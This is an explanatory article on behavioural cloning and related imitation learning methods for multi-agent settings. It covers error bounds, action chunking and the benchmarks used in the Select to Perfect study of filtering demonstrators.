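# Behavioural cloning and the baselines for filtered imitation learning in multi-agent settings

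## What imitation learning is and where behavioural cloning fits

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of how people or other programs have acted. It suits tasks where showing good behaviour is easier than defining it. For example, a driving instructor would struggle to write a formula for considerate driving, but can drive considerately while a computer logs the pedals and the wheel. Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The program learns to predict the action the driver took in each recorded situation, and when it later controls a car, it takes the action it predicts the driver would take.

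Large collections of such records usually come from many people, some of whom drive badly, and a program that copies everyone copies the bad driving too. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for groups of interacting agents, using recordings of whole groups with one score for how well each group did. It tests whether copying only the helpful members gives a better result than copying everybody, copying every member of the successful groups, or using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards.

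### States, actions and games with several players

In a driving example with four cars at a junction, the *state* is a description of the scene at one moment, here each car's position and speed and the colour of the lights. An *action* is what one driver does next, such as braking or turning left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When the light turns amber, a cautious driver's policy might give braking a probability of 0.9, while an impatient driver's might give it only 0.2. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions over one *episode*, which here runs from the first car's arrival until the last car has left. A *reward* is a number for each step, such as minus 100 for a collision, and *reinforcement learning* trains a policy to maximise total reward, usually by trial and error.

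For a single driver on an empty road, the standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. A *Markov game* extends the model to several agents in one environment. At time step $t$ each of the $m$ agents takes an action $a_i^t$ from its own set of actions, and the environment moves from state $s^t$ to state $s^{t+1}$ with probability

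$$P(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a_1^t, \ldots, a_m^t).$$

This probability depends on all the agents' actions at once, which causes most of the difficulty in multi-agent settings. For example, whether a driver can safely brake at an amber light depends on what the driver behind does.

Franzmeyer and colleagues leave out the rewards of a full Markov game and keep the states, a distribution over starting states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the episode length $T$. Their data consist of *collective trajectories* $\tau = (s_0, \mathbf{a}_0, \ldots, s_T)$, where the bold $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the actions of all the agents. Each trajectory has a single *desirability score*, which in their driving example reflects the number of incidents. One score per episode gives much less information than a reward at every step. If there is a collision among the four drivers at the junction, the score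 is bad for all four, and we can't tell from it which driver was at fault.

The *demonstrators*, the people or programs whose behaviour is in the data, can outnumber the places in the game. For example, two hundred drivers might pass through the junction in different groups of four. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the game is symmetric, so that agents can swap places without changing it. Real drivers rarely know the full state, since a lorry may hide a cyclist, so many models give each agent only a local observation. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) uses the full state in its theory but replaces it with the joint observations of all the agents in practice.

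### What each family of methods needs

Imitation learning methods differ in what a researcher needs besides the recordings. If the recordings are old and show strangers' behaviour, these requirements determine which methods the researcher can use.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning, using only recorded demonstrations, with the situations as inputs and the actions as labels. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) calls it one of the simplest approaches to imitation learning. The policy never acts during training, so training requires neither a simulator nor a real environment. The weakness is compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the policy into states that the demonstrators never visited, where it makes more mistakes.

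*Interactive imitation* addresses that weakness by consulting the expert during training. The best-known method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In its basic version, the researcher first trains an ordinary clone of the expert. The clone then acts, and the expert labels each state the clone reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The researcher adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats the cycle, so that the data come to cover the states the learner itself reaches.

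Ross and colleagues tried this with a human expert on a kart-racing game and with a near-optimal planning program on Super Mario Bros. Unlike a planner, a person can't answer queries all day. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes variants that ration the expert's effort. ThriftyDAgger requests help only in states that look novel or risky, while in HG-DAgger the human decides when to take over. None of these methods work with a dataset of anonymous drivers, because the drivers can't be queried.

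*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts by inferring the demonstrator's goals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. More than one reward function can fit, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so Ng and Russell begin by characterising the whole set that fits. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Getting a policy from a reward function still requires reinforcement learning, and according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), this step assumes that the agent can interact with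 the environment.

*Adversarial imitation* trains a policy without a separate search for a reward function. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The policy receives reward for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's. The demonstrator does not have to provide anything more after the initial demonstrations, but the policy must repeatedly act in the environment to generate new pairs for the discriminator. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this can be dangerous on physical machines and requires heavy computation in simulation.

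More complex methods do not always outperform behavioural cloning. The *Behavioral Cloning (BC)* page of the imitation software library lists GAIL among the "more robust approaches" to learning from demonstrations, but Carroll and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that clones modelled human players in a cooking game better than GAIL did. They had only about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, so the result may not generalise, but it is a reason not to assume that every alternative beats cloning.

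*Offline distribution matching* aims at the same match between policy and demonstrator without letting the policy act at all. Its main representatives are the DICE methods, whose name refers to distribution correction estimation. They work with the *occupancy* of a policy, roughly the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

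Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. Bui and colleagues look for the policy that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^{\pi}\,\|\,\rho^{E}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^{\pi}\,\|\,\rho^{U}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution lies from another, $\rho^{E}$ is the occupancy in the expert recordings and $\rho^{U}$ the occupancy in all the recordings, good and bad. The expert term pulls the policy towards the experts. The other term, with weight $\alpha$, keeps it close to behaviour that the dataset covers. Measuring $\rho^{\pi}$ directly would take *rollouts*, episodes in which the trained policy acts in the environment. The DICE methods avoid them by estimating the ratio of $\rho^{\pi}$ to $\rho^{U}$, which turns the whole objective into averages over recorded data. A constraint ensures that the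 resulting occupancy is one that some policy could produce, given how the environment moves from state to state.

To use the formula, someone must know which recordings are the expert ones. DemoDICE, as *CEIL* (2023) describes it, matches the expert's state-action pairs and also uses a supplementary set of imperfect demonstrations. SMODICE, the method of *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022), matches only the states, so it doesn't need the expert's actions. Bui and colleagues start with recordings that aren't labelled by quality and create the labels in their first stage. A large language model compares pairs of trajectories, another model turns the comparisons into rewards, and the highest-ranking trajectories become the expert set.

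| Family | What it needs | Does the policy act during training? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded states and actions | No | The cloned players of Carroll and colleagues |
| Interactive imitation | An expert who answers queries or takes over | Yes | DAgger, HG-DAgger |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recordings and an environment or simulator | Yes | Abbeel and Ng's algorithm |
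| Adversarial imitation | Recordings and an environment or simulator | Yes | GAIL |
| Offline distribution matching | Recordings, usually with some marked as expert | No | DemoDICE, SMODICE, MisoDICE |

Franzmeyer and colleagues aimed to learn from recordings alone, which leaves behavioural cloning and offline distribution matching as the available methods. They note that earlier work on multi-agent imitation typically assumed both optimal demonstrators and access to a simulator. They had neither, and they built on behavioural cloning.

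Behavioural cloning is one kind of imitation learning, so "imitation learning versus behavioural cloning" usually means other kinds of imitation learning versus cloning. The phrase is understandable because researchers have often presented new methods as improvements on cloning. Ross and colleagues called plain supervised training the "traditional approach to imitation learning" and presented DAgger as an improvement on it, and later researchers have introduced their methods in much the same way.

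Three of the four methods compared in *Select to Perfect* are behavioural cloning, and they differ only in their training data. EV2BC clones selected individuals, Group-BC clones the members of selected groups, and the baseline labelled BC clones everyone.

The fourth method is offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from a fixed dataset but uses recorded rewards to find a policy with a high total reward, whereas behavioural cloning reproduces the recorded actions. Gao and colleagues stress that the method is limited by its dataset, which provides no evidence about outcomes it doesn't contain.

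### Where behavioural cloning came from

Surveys usually trace behavioural cloning to Dean Pomerleau's road-following network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), for example, credits his 1988 paper, *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). The paper deserves credit for the idea of learning to steer from examples, but its network did not imitate anyone. The network took a small camera image and a laser range reading and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, and the correct answer for each was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus, at half a metre per second.

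*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) introduced the human driver and replaced the artificial images with live ones. A person drove the van for about five minutes while the network learned to match the person's steering. The main difficulty was that a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data would contain no examples of getting back to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. Even in this early work, with only one demonstrator, bad demonstrations were a practical nuisance. The training set held 200 scenes, and Pomerleau replaced some of them at random as new ones came in, partly to keep the driver's steering mistakes from accumulating.

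The term "behavioural cloning" comes from a neighbouring line of work that used decision trees instead of neural networks. Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, which grew out of a 1995 meeting, describes the method as feeding the logged actions of skilled human operators to a program that produces a control strategy. In its main example, three people each flew the same seven-stage flight plan 30 times in a flight simulator, which gave about 90,000 recorded events. A tree-building program then used these events to derive rules for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps at each stage.

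The experimenters built a separate autopilot for each of the three pilots, because they flew the same plan in different ways. One pilot might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. The autopilots could fly more smoothly than the pilots, since pruning the decision trees removed many of the pilots' stray movements. But they could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the recordings.

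### Three test environments

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran their comparison in three simulated worlds of increasing complexity. The smallest is *Tragedy of the Commons*, in which several agents draw on a shared pool of resources. The pool starts at 200 units and grows by 25 per cent at each step, less whatever the agents take:

$$x_{t+1} = \max\Big(1.25\,x_t - \sum_i c_{ti},\; 0\Big),$$

where $c_{ti}$ is the amount that agent $i$ takes at step $t$. An empty pool stays empty. Each agent follows one of four fixed rules: take a set amount, take a set amount unless that would exhaust the pool, take a set percentage, or take the average of what the others took at the previous step. Group size matters a good deal here. Three agents who take 10 units each leave the pool growing, since they remove 30 units against an initial growth of 50, while ten such agents empty it at the fourth step. The experiments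 used groups of three and groups of ten. Three different scores measure how a group did: the size of the pool at the end, the total that the agents consumed, and the consumption of the agent who got least.

Carroll and colleagues built *Overcooked*, a simplified version of a video game about a shared kitchen, because existing environments did not make coordination hard enough. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, and Franzmeyer and colleagues used two of them: Cramped Room, where the players easily bump into each other, and Coordination Ring, where they have to move around a loop without blocking one another. An episode lasts 400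 steps, and the desirability score is the number of soups the pair produces.

The *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), released by Samvelyan and colleagues in 2019, consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent commands one unit, sees only part of the field, and must cooperate with its teammates against an enemy controlled by the game's built-in program. Franzmeyer and colleagues chose three battles with teams of three to six agents. Each battle is named after its line-up, so in 3s_vs_5z three long-range stalkers face five close-combat zealots. In the original challenge, each map fixes the units and their starting positions, so a policy can have some success by memorising a sequence of moves. Its 2023 successor, SMACv2, by Ellis and colleagues, randomises the unit types and starting positions in each battle, which makes memorised sequences far less useful.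 Bui and colleagues tested MisoDICE on both versions, while Franzmeyer and colleagues used only the original.

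## Training a behavioural cloning policy on multi-agent data

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained all their Overcooked clones with code from Carroll and colleagues, who had needed a model of how people play the game so that they could train an artificial partner to cook with people. The code turns recordings of pairs into a policy that controls a single cook.

### From joint recordings to training examples

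Carroll and colleagues hired people online to play in pairs for about 1,200 time steps per game. They kept about 16 games for each kitchen, or about 18,000 time steps. Each recorded step contains the state and both players' actions, $(s_t, (a_t^1, a_t^2))$. Because the clone would control only one player, they split every game into two sequences, one of pairs $(s_t, a_t^1)$ and one of pairs $(s_t, a_t^2)$. This doubled the data to about 36,000 examples per kitchen. With ten players, the same split would give ten sequences per game.

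Splitting the games loses some information. The partner's position is part of the state, but the partner's simultaneous action is not, so the clone learns each player's choices as if the two players chose independently. Suppose two cooks often meet head-on in a narrow passage. In half of the recordings the first cook gives way, in the other half the second does, and they never collide. The clone learns to give way with probability 0.5. When two copies of it meet, both push forward a quarter of the time and both step back another quarter.

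Before the split, Carroll and colleagues also discarded games that ended early and games with a reward below roughly what one person could earn alone, which was 220 in Cramped Room and 150 in Coordination Ring. Their clone was therefore never trained on the weakest pairs. Franzmeyer and colleagues went back to the raw recordings and did no manual filtering, because they wanted to study bad play.

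The next step is to choose the inputs. A network can take the whole state as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object. Carroll and colleagues used that encoding for their reinforcement learning agents, which could train in the simulator. The clone had only the recordings to learn from, so they gave it 64 hand-designed features. Most of these give the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook and the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser, serving counter and pot. The rest cover the direction the player faces, any empty counters next to the player, and the player's position in the kitchen.

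Relative positions help when data are scarce, because what the clone learns at one end of the kitchen about an onion one step to its left also applies at the other end. They also identify which of the two cooks the network controls, which a plain picture of the kitchen would not. But the clone can't use anything the designer left out. These features describe only the present moment, so the clone can't detect a habit that its partner has shown over the last minute.

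Researchers must also decide whether the agents share one network. Carroll and colleagues trained one network per kitchen on both players' examples. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise learn a single policy and copy it to every agent, which fits their assumption that the agents are interchangeable. A shared network has more data to learn from. Separate networks make more sense when roles require different behaviour, as with a goalkeeper and a striker, although a shared network can also handle different roles if its input includes the role.

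Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, applied the same procedure to four new kitchens, with 28 to 31 joint games in each. They considered training one clone per person, but couldn't collect enough play from each person to train an effective clone.

### The loss

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for a choice among separate actions is the same as the cross-entropy loss that Carroll and colleagues used:

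$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\;\sum_{(s,\,a^i)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a^i \mid s).$$

The outer sum runs over the demonstrators and the inner sum over each demonstrator's steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues train only on selected demonstrators by multiplying each term by 1 if the demonstrator passes their threshold and by 0 otherwise.

Here is the loss for three examples from a kitchen, using natural logarithms:

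| Recorded action | Probability the network gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Move up | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Interact | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Stand still | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The total is 3.22, or 1.07 per example. A network that gave all six actions equal probability would have a loss of 1.79 per example, so this one has learned something. Most of its loss comes from the third example. Training corrects confident mistakes like this one most strongly, because raising the third probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the loss by 0.69, while raising the first from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce it by only 0.12.

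For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared error $\sum \lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$. If three predictions are off by 1, 2 and 5 degrees, the loss is 1 + 4 + 25 = 30. Minimising this loss is again equivalent to minimising the negative log-likelihood if the demonstrator's angle is normally distributed around the predicted angle with fixed variance.

The Overcooked network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Carroll and colleagues randomly split the games for each kitchen into two halves and trained a clone on each, so that one clone could later stand in for a human who was not in the other's training data. Each clone had about 18,000 examples, with 85 per cent used for training and 15 per cent for validation. Training took 90 to 120 passes through the data, depending on the kitchen.

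A clone doesn't have to be a neural network. For Tragedy of the Commons, Franzmeyer and colleagues divided the states and actions into bins and used the average frequency of each action in each binned state as the policy. If the demonstrators took 10 units in seven out of ten visits to a state, the clone takes 10 units there with probability 0.7. For a lookup table, these frequencies minimise the loss above.

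### Rollouts and the clones that got stuck

The loss measures how well the clone predicts recorded actions, so researchers run rollouts to measure how well it plays. In a multi-agent game, the other agents also need a policy, and the simplest choice is a copy of the same clone. Carroll and colleagues paired each clone with itself for 100 games of 400 steps. In three of the five kitchens, including both that Franzmeyer and colleagues later used, most clones performed about as well as an average human. In the other two they did much worse.

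Sometimes the clones got stuck, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. The clone has no memory, so if the state doesn't change, neither do its action probabilities. A clone that strongly favours walking forward will keep walking into an obstacle, whereas a person would soon try something else. Carroll and colleagues added a hand-written rule that made a clone take a random action if it had been stuck in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, the rule did not otherwise affect the clones' behaviour much. But the scores measure the clone and the rule together, so anyone comparing clones should apply the same rule to all of them.

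### Compounding error

In recordings, people rarely walk into a partner for many steps, so the clone has few examples of how to recover. This is compounding error, in which one mistake leads to others.

Ross and Bagnell published the classical bound on the damage in 2010, and it follows from a short argument. Let an episode have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's in the states that the *demonstrator* reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the episode.

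Now imagine that the clone and the demonstrator start in the same state and have the same luck. Until they first disagree they pass through the same states, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, in the worst case, the clone pays an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step, including step $t$ itself. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

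$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi$ is the clone and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. A longer episode hurts twice, because it gives the clone more chances to go wrong and more time to pay for each mistake.

If a clone errs once in a thousand steps, the bound on its extra cost is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ over 100 steps and $400^2 \times 0.001 = 160$ over 400 steps, the length of an Overcooked episode. The bound grows sixteenfold when the episode is four times as long. If each mistake cost 1 and had no further consequences, the extra cost over 400 steps would be only 0.4.

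Ross and colleagues point out that quadratic growth can happen in practice. In an example they take from Kääriäinen, a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. At the same error rate, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 steps when fed its own outputs, compared with 0.1 when fed correct inputs.

If $m$ clones play in one game and each errs with probability $\epsilon$ at a given step, the probability that at least one errs can be as high as $m\epsilon$, and the bound grows from $T^2\epsilon$ to $mT^2\epsilon$. For two cooks and 400 steps, it rises from 160 to 320, out of a maximum of 400.

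The bound is a worst case, though, and a poor guide to how well clones of human players perform. At 400 steps it exceeds the maximum possible cost once a single clone's error rate passes 0.25 per cent. Nobody predicts human key presses that accurately, but in three kitchens most of the Overcooked clones cooked about as well as an average person. Many mistakes in a kitchen are harmless. For example, a cook who steps the wrong way can step back.

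### How DAgger avoids it

DAgger makes use of this possibility of recovery. As its expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches, the researcher can train and measure the policy on those states. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the learner's own states, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

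$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most $u$ to the loss, and only when the two disagree, so $T$ replacements add at most $uT\epsilon$ in expectation. If an expert cook can undo any mistake with an added loss of at most 5, then an error rate of 0.001 over 400 steps gives a bound of 2, instead of the 160 given by $T^2\epsilon$.

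In some tasks the expert can't recover either. When a car has gone over a cliff, for example, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left, so DAgger's bound is no better than the clone's. DAgger's error rate is also harder to keep low, because a single policy has to fit the expert's answers in all the states that earlier versions of the learner reached. Early versions can reach many irrelevant states, so Ross and colleagues let the expert control some of the steps in the first rounds. Their guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

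### When a longer episode does no harm

For many years researchers took the quadratic bound as evidence that cloning was inherently worse than methods that query an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the analysis and the choice of loss. If the clone minimises the log-loss given above, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it falls short of the expert's expected total reward by at most

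$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward in an episode, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Episode length doesn't appear in the bound, so with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone loses at most about 8.5 per cent of $R$ whether an episode lasts 40 steps or 4,000.

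The older analysis bounds the error rate per step and then multiplies by the number of steps to cover a whole episode. Foster and colleagues directly bound the probability of *any* disagreement during an episode. They can do this because the log-loss sums the log-probabilities of all the actions in a trajectory, so minimising it fits the probability of the whole trajectory. For a deterministic expert, the probability of any disagreement is also the same whether the clone or the expert is acting, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the clone's own therefore does not increase this probability. This result is consistent with the $T^2\epsilon$ bound, which starts from a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues start from a given number of trajectories.

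The result depends on several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among the candidates.
- The network must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all networks in practice do. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the episode, and DAgger can again do better.
- The total reward $R$ must not itself grow with the episode. If every step can bring a reward of up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to the length, which is still better than its square.
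- The expert must be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state.

People don't meet the last condition, because their actions vary. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. When every step can bring a reward, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy again grows with the square of the trajectory length in the worst case, and querying the expert doesn't help. The first condition is also doubtful for a dataset with many demonstrators, because no single policy produced it. And 16 trajectories are too few for the deterministic bound to guarantee anything about the Overcooked clones. Even with only 1,000 candidate policies, it would allow a loss of about five times the maximum reward.

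Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by varying episode length in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The clone's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with length in the walking task and shrank slightly in the game. Length also made little difference in simple language-generation experiments, though those results were less clear.

### Continuous actions

All the bounds so far count disagreements, which works when a cook chooses among six actions but not when a driver turns a steering wheel. If the expert steers 2.00 degrees and the clone 2.01, that counts as a disagreement, and this will happen at practically every step. The outcome then depends on whether small differences fade or grow. A deviation of 0.001 that shrinks by 10 per cent at each step soon disappears, but one that grows by 10 per cent reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

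Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. In their proof, the expert and the clone are both smooth and deterministic, except that the clone may add random noise that doesn't depend on the state. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning.

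The proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart using the recordings. Each has an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Both systems are stable when left alone, so a learner could keep them stable by doing nothing, but it would then imitate the experts badly. A learner that imitates well destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that applying no control eventually beat every policy they had trained.

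This result also concerns the worst case, and the walking task in which Foster and colleagues saw no harm from longer episodes also has continuous actions. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, plain cloning works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. In stable systems, more complex policies can also avoid the failure in their construction, for instance policies whose randomness depends on the state or which commit to several actions at a time. If the system is unstable, no algorithm that has only the expert's ordinary recordings is safe in the worst case.

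The exponential result matters little for the three benchmarks of Franzmeyer and colleagues, because Overcooked and StarCraft have discrete actions and the researchers divide the continuous amounts in Tragedy of the Commons into bins. It would matter for a clone trained on real driving.

### Predicting several actions at once

Most recent robot policies predict a *chunk* of actions, say the next ten, and carry out several of them before looking at the scene again. This works well in practice, even though the robot ignores new information in the meantime. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. A slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can feed its own errors back into a stable system and make it unstable. During a chunk there is no feedback, so the system has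 time to settle. They prove that if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the error in rollouts is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the episode. The guarantee doesn't hold if the robot predicts ten actions but carries out only the first.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the actions the machine carries out while the expert demonstrates, but recording the actions the expert intended. They leave some demonstrations undisturbed. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations, much as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did. Unlike DAgger, this takes only one round of data collection. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly. The method can't be used on existing recordings, because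 the disturbances must be added during the demonstration.

A more recent study casts doubt on whether the chunk itself causes the improvement. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. They used human demonstrations from two collections of simulated robot tasks, Libero and Robomimic. The table gives success rates in per cent.

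| Tasks | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 the delayed policy did better than chunking, so executing actions without new observations can't be the main benefit of chunking there. One of the two reasons Lazzati and colleagues give for why old observations help is that people don't act on the present state alone. In one task the demonstrators paused for several steps when they reached a drawer handle, although nothing in the scene was changing. A single-step policy can learn only that people at the handle sometimes wait and sometimes move, while a delayed policy can use an earlier position to infer when the arm arrived. Carroll and colleagues' clone had the same limitation as the single-step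 policy when it walked into its partner.

The other reason is that errors have had less time to build up in an older observation. In a worst-case analysis, Lazzati and colleagues show that the error of a single-step policy can grow like $2^H$ over $H$ steps. A policy that uses chunks or delays of $k$ steps has a bound that grows like $(k+1)^{H/k}$, if it predicts the expert's actions equally well that far ahead. For $H = 20$ and $k = 5$, this is a factor of about 1,300, compared with about a million for the single-step policy.

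Delay doesn't fully explain the advantage of chunked policies, as the Tool Hang results show. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, so Lazzati and colleagues argue that it behaves like a group of models whose errors partly cancel. To test this, they took a chunked policy and picked a random delay at every step, which recovered most of the advantage on Tool Hang without executing any chunks.

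These experiments involve a single controller, and it is unclear how far their results apply to games with several agents. For example, a cook who acts on the state of the kitchen ten steps ago may well walk into a partner who has moved since.

### Why held-out prediction error can mislead

Researchers can evaluate a clone, like any supervised model, by its error on held-out data. They should preferably hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode are almost identical. A high error suggests that the clone will perform poorly, but a low error is weaker evidence that it will perform well, since the held-out data contain only states that the demonstrators reached. In a multi-agent game, the other agents in those episodes were also demonstrators, whereas in a rollout they may be clones that behave differently.

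Choosing a method by its held-out error can favour the one that succeeds less often, as happened in Lazzati and colleagues' results. Averaged over four Robomimic tasks, a delayed policy with the right delay predicted held-out actions more accurately than the chunked policy. But the best delayed policy succeeded less often than the best chunked policy on all four tasks.

The machinery between the policy and the world can also reverse a ranking. On many robots the policy only sets a target position, and a controller turns it into motor forces. The controller has a stiffness, which determines how hard it pulls towards the target, and a damping, which determines how strongly it resists movement. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, shows that in the simplest model with one joint, the variance of the robot's position error is

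$$\frac{\sigma^2 \times \text{stiffness}}{2 \times \text{damping}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the prediction errors. Suppose that one robot has $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a stiffness four times its damping, and another has $\sigma^2 = 2$ and equal stiffness and damping. The second predicts twice as badly, but its position error has a variance of 1 instead of 2. Seo reports that Bronars and colleagues found this pattern in experiments, where soft, heavily damped controllers gave more successful clones despite a higher validation loss.

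Rollouts are therefore the better test, and the Overcooked researchers used them both to judge their clones and to choose among them. Carroll and colleagues trained five pairs of clones per kitchen and picked one clone of each kind by hand after comparing their rewards. When Knott and colleagues needed a single clone as a training partner, they took the best performer out of 20. Both groups could run rollouts because the kitchens are simulated. A researcher who has only recordings of real traffic has to choose by held-out error or put an untested clone on the road.

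Average reward in rollouts can still fail to reveal rare failures. Knott and colleagues wrote tests for unusual situations, such as a partner who stands still or a counter covered with stray dishes, and applied them to agents trained by reinforcement learning to cook with simulated human partners. Starting the training games from varied states taken from human play improved the agents' test results, but their average reward stayed the same or fell.

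## What a clone learns when demonstrators differ

Most of the results so far concern a clone of one expert. Franzmeyer and colleagues have many demonstrators, and they assume that the mere presence of some of them markedly lowers a group's score. The cloning loss does not include this effect. If some drivers run a red light and others stop, both supply training examples, and the network lowers its loss by predicting both behaviours.

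### The clone as a weighted average

Consider the part of the loss that comes from a single state $s$. Demonstrator $i$ spends $n_i(s)$ recorded steps there and follows the policy $\pi_i$, so the pooled data contain about

$$N(s,a) = \sum_i n_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

examples of action $a$. If the clone gives action $a$ the probability $q(a)$, the loss from this state is $-\sum_a N(s,a)\log q(a)$. Moving a sliver of probability from one action to another changes the loss in proportion to the difference between their values of $N(s,a)/q(a)$. At the minimum no such move helps, so this ratio is the same for every action, and $q(a)$ is proportional to $N(s,a)$. Dividing by the total number of steps in $s$ gives the clone's policy:

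$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s), \qquad w_i(s) = \frac{n_i(s)}{\sum_j n_j(s)}.$$

In each state, the clone's policy is the average of the demonstrators' policies, weighted by how much data each contributed in that state. A lookup table like the one for Tragedy of the Commons computes this average directly. A neural network approximates it, because training on one state also changes the network's output in similar states.

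Behavioural cloning weights each demonstrator by the number of steps recorded from them. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 50 demonstrations per task from each of six people who steered a robot arm remotely. The less skilled people took longer to finish, so they supplied more steps in the same number of demonstrations and had more influence on the clone.

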